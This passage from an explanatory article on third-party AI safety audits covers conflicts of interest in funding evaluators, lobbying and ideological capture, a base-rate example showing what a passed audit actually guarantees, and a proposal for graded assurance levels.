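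Any fund also gives evaluators a reason to please whoever runs it. If a government that wanted to promote its AI industry ran the fund, evaluators might learn to keep alarming findings quiet, while an agency that wanted more staff and power might prefer such findings. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the overseer could be independent of the government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. Lawmakers would still write the overseer's rules, and developers lobby lawmakers. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web.

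People who share one view of AI risk could also capture a fund. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about risk. They believe the field concentrates on catastrophes and neglects more common harms. Someone who fears a catastrophe could answer that testing AI classroom tutors takes money away from preventing a pandemic.

Banning shares or outside income won't settle this disagreement about priorities. Kalkar and colleagues would let legislators decide which risks require an evaluation, and admit that nobody yet has a good way to identify ideological conflicts of interest. For the most important models, a fund could hire two evaluators with opposing views and publish where they disagree.

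People may trust a formally independent audit more than they should. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

Independence also doesn't make an auditor better at finding dangers. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an honest auditor catches half of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. Customers who assume the auditor catches 90% will put the chance at 1.1%, and may give the model access to systems they would otherwise have kept off limits.

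Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state which of four levels of assurance it provides, and that its conclusions expire automatically once the model or its safeguards have changed too much. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. The best current practice reaches level one, the lowest, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.
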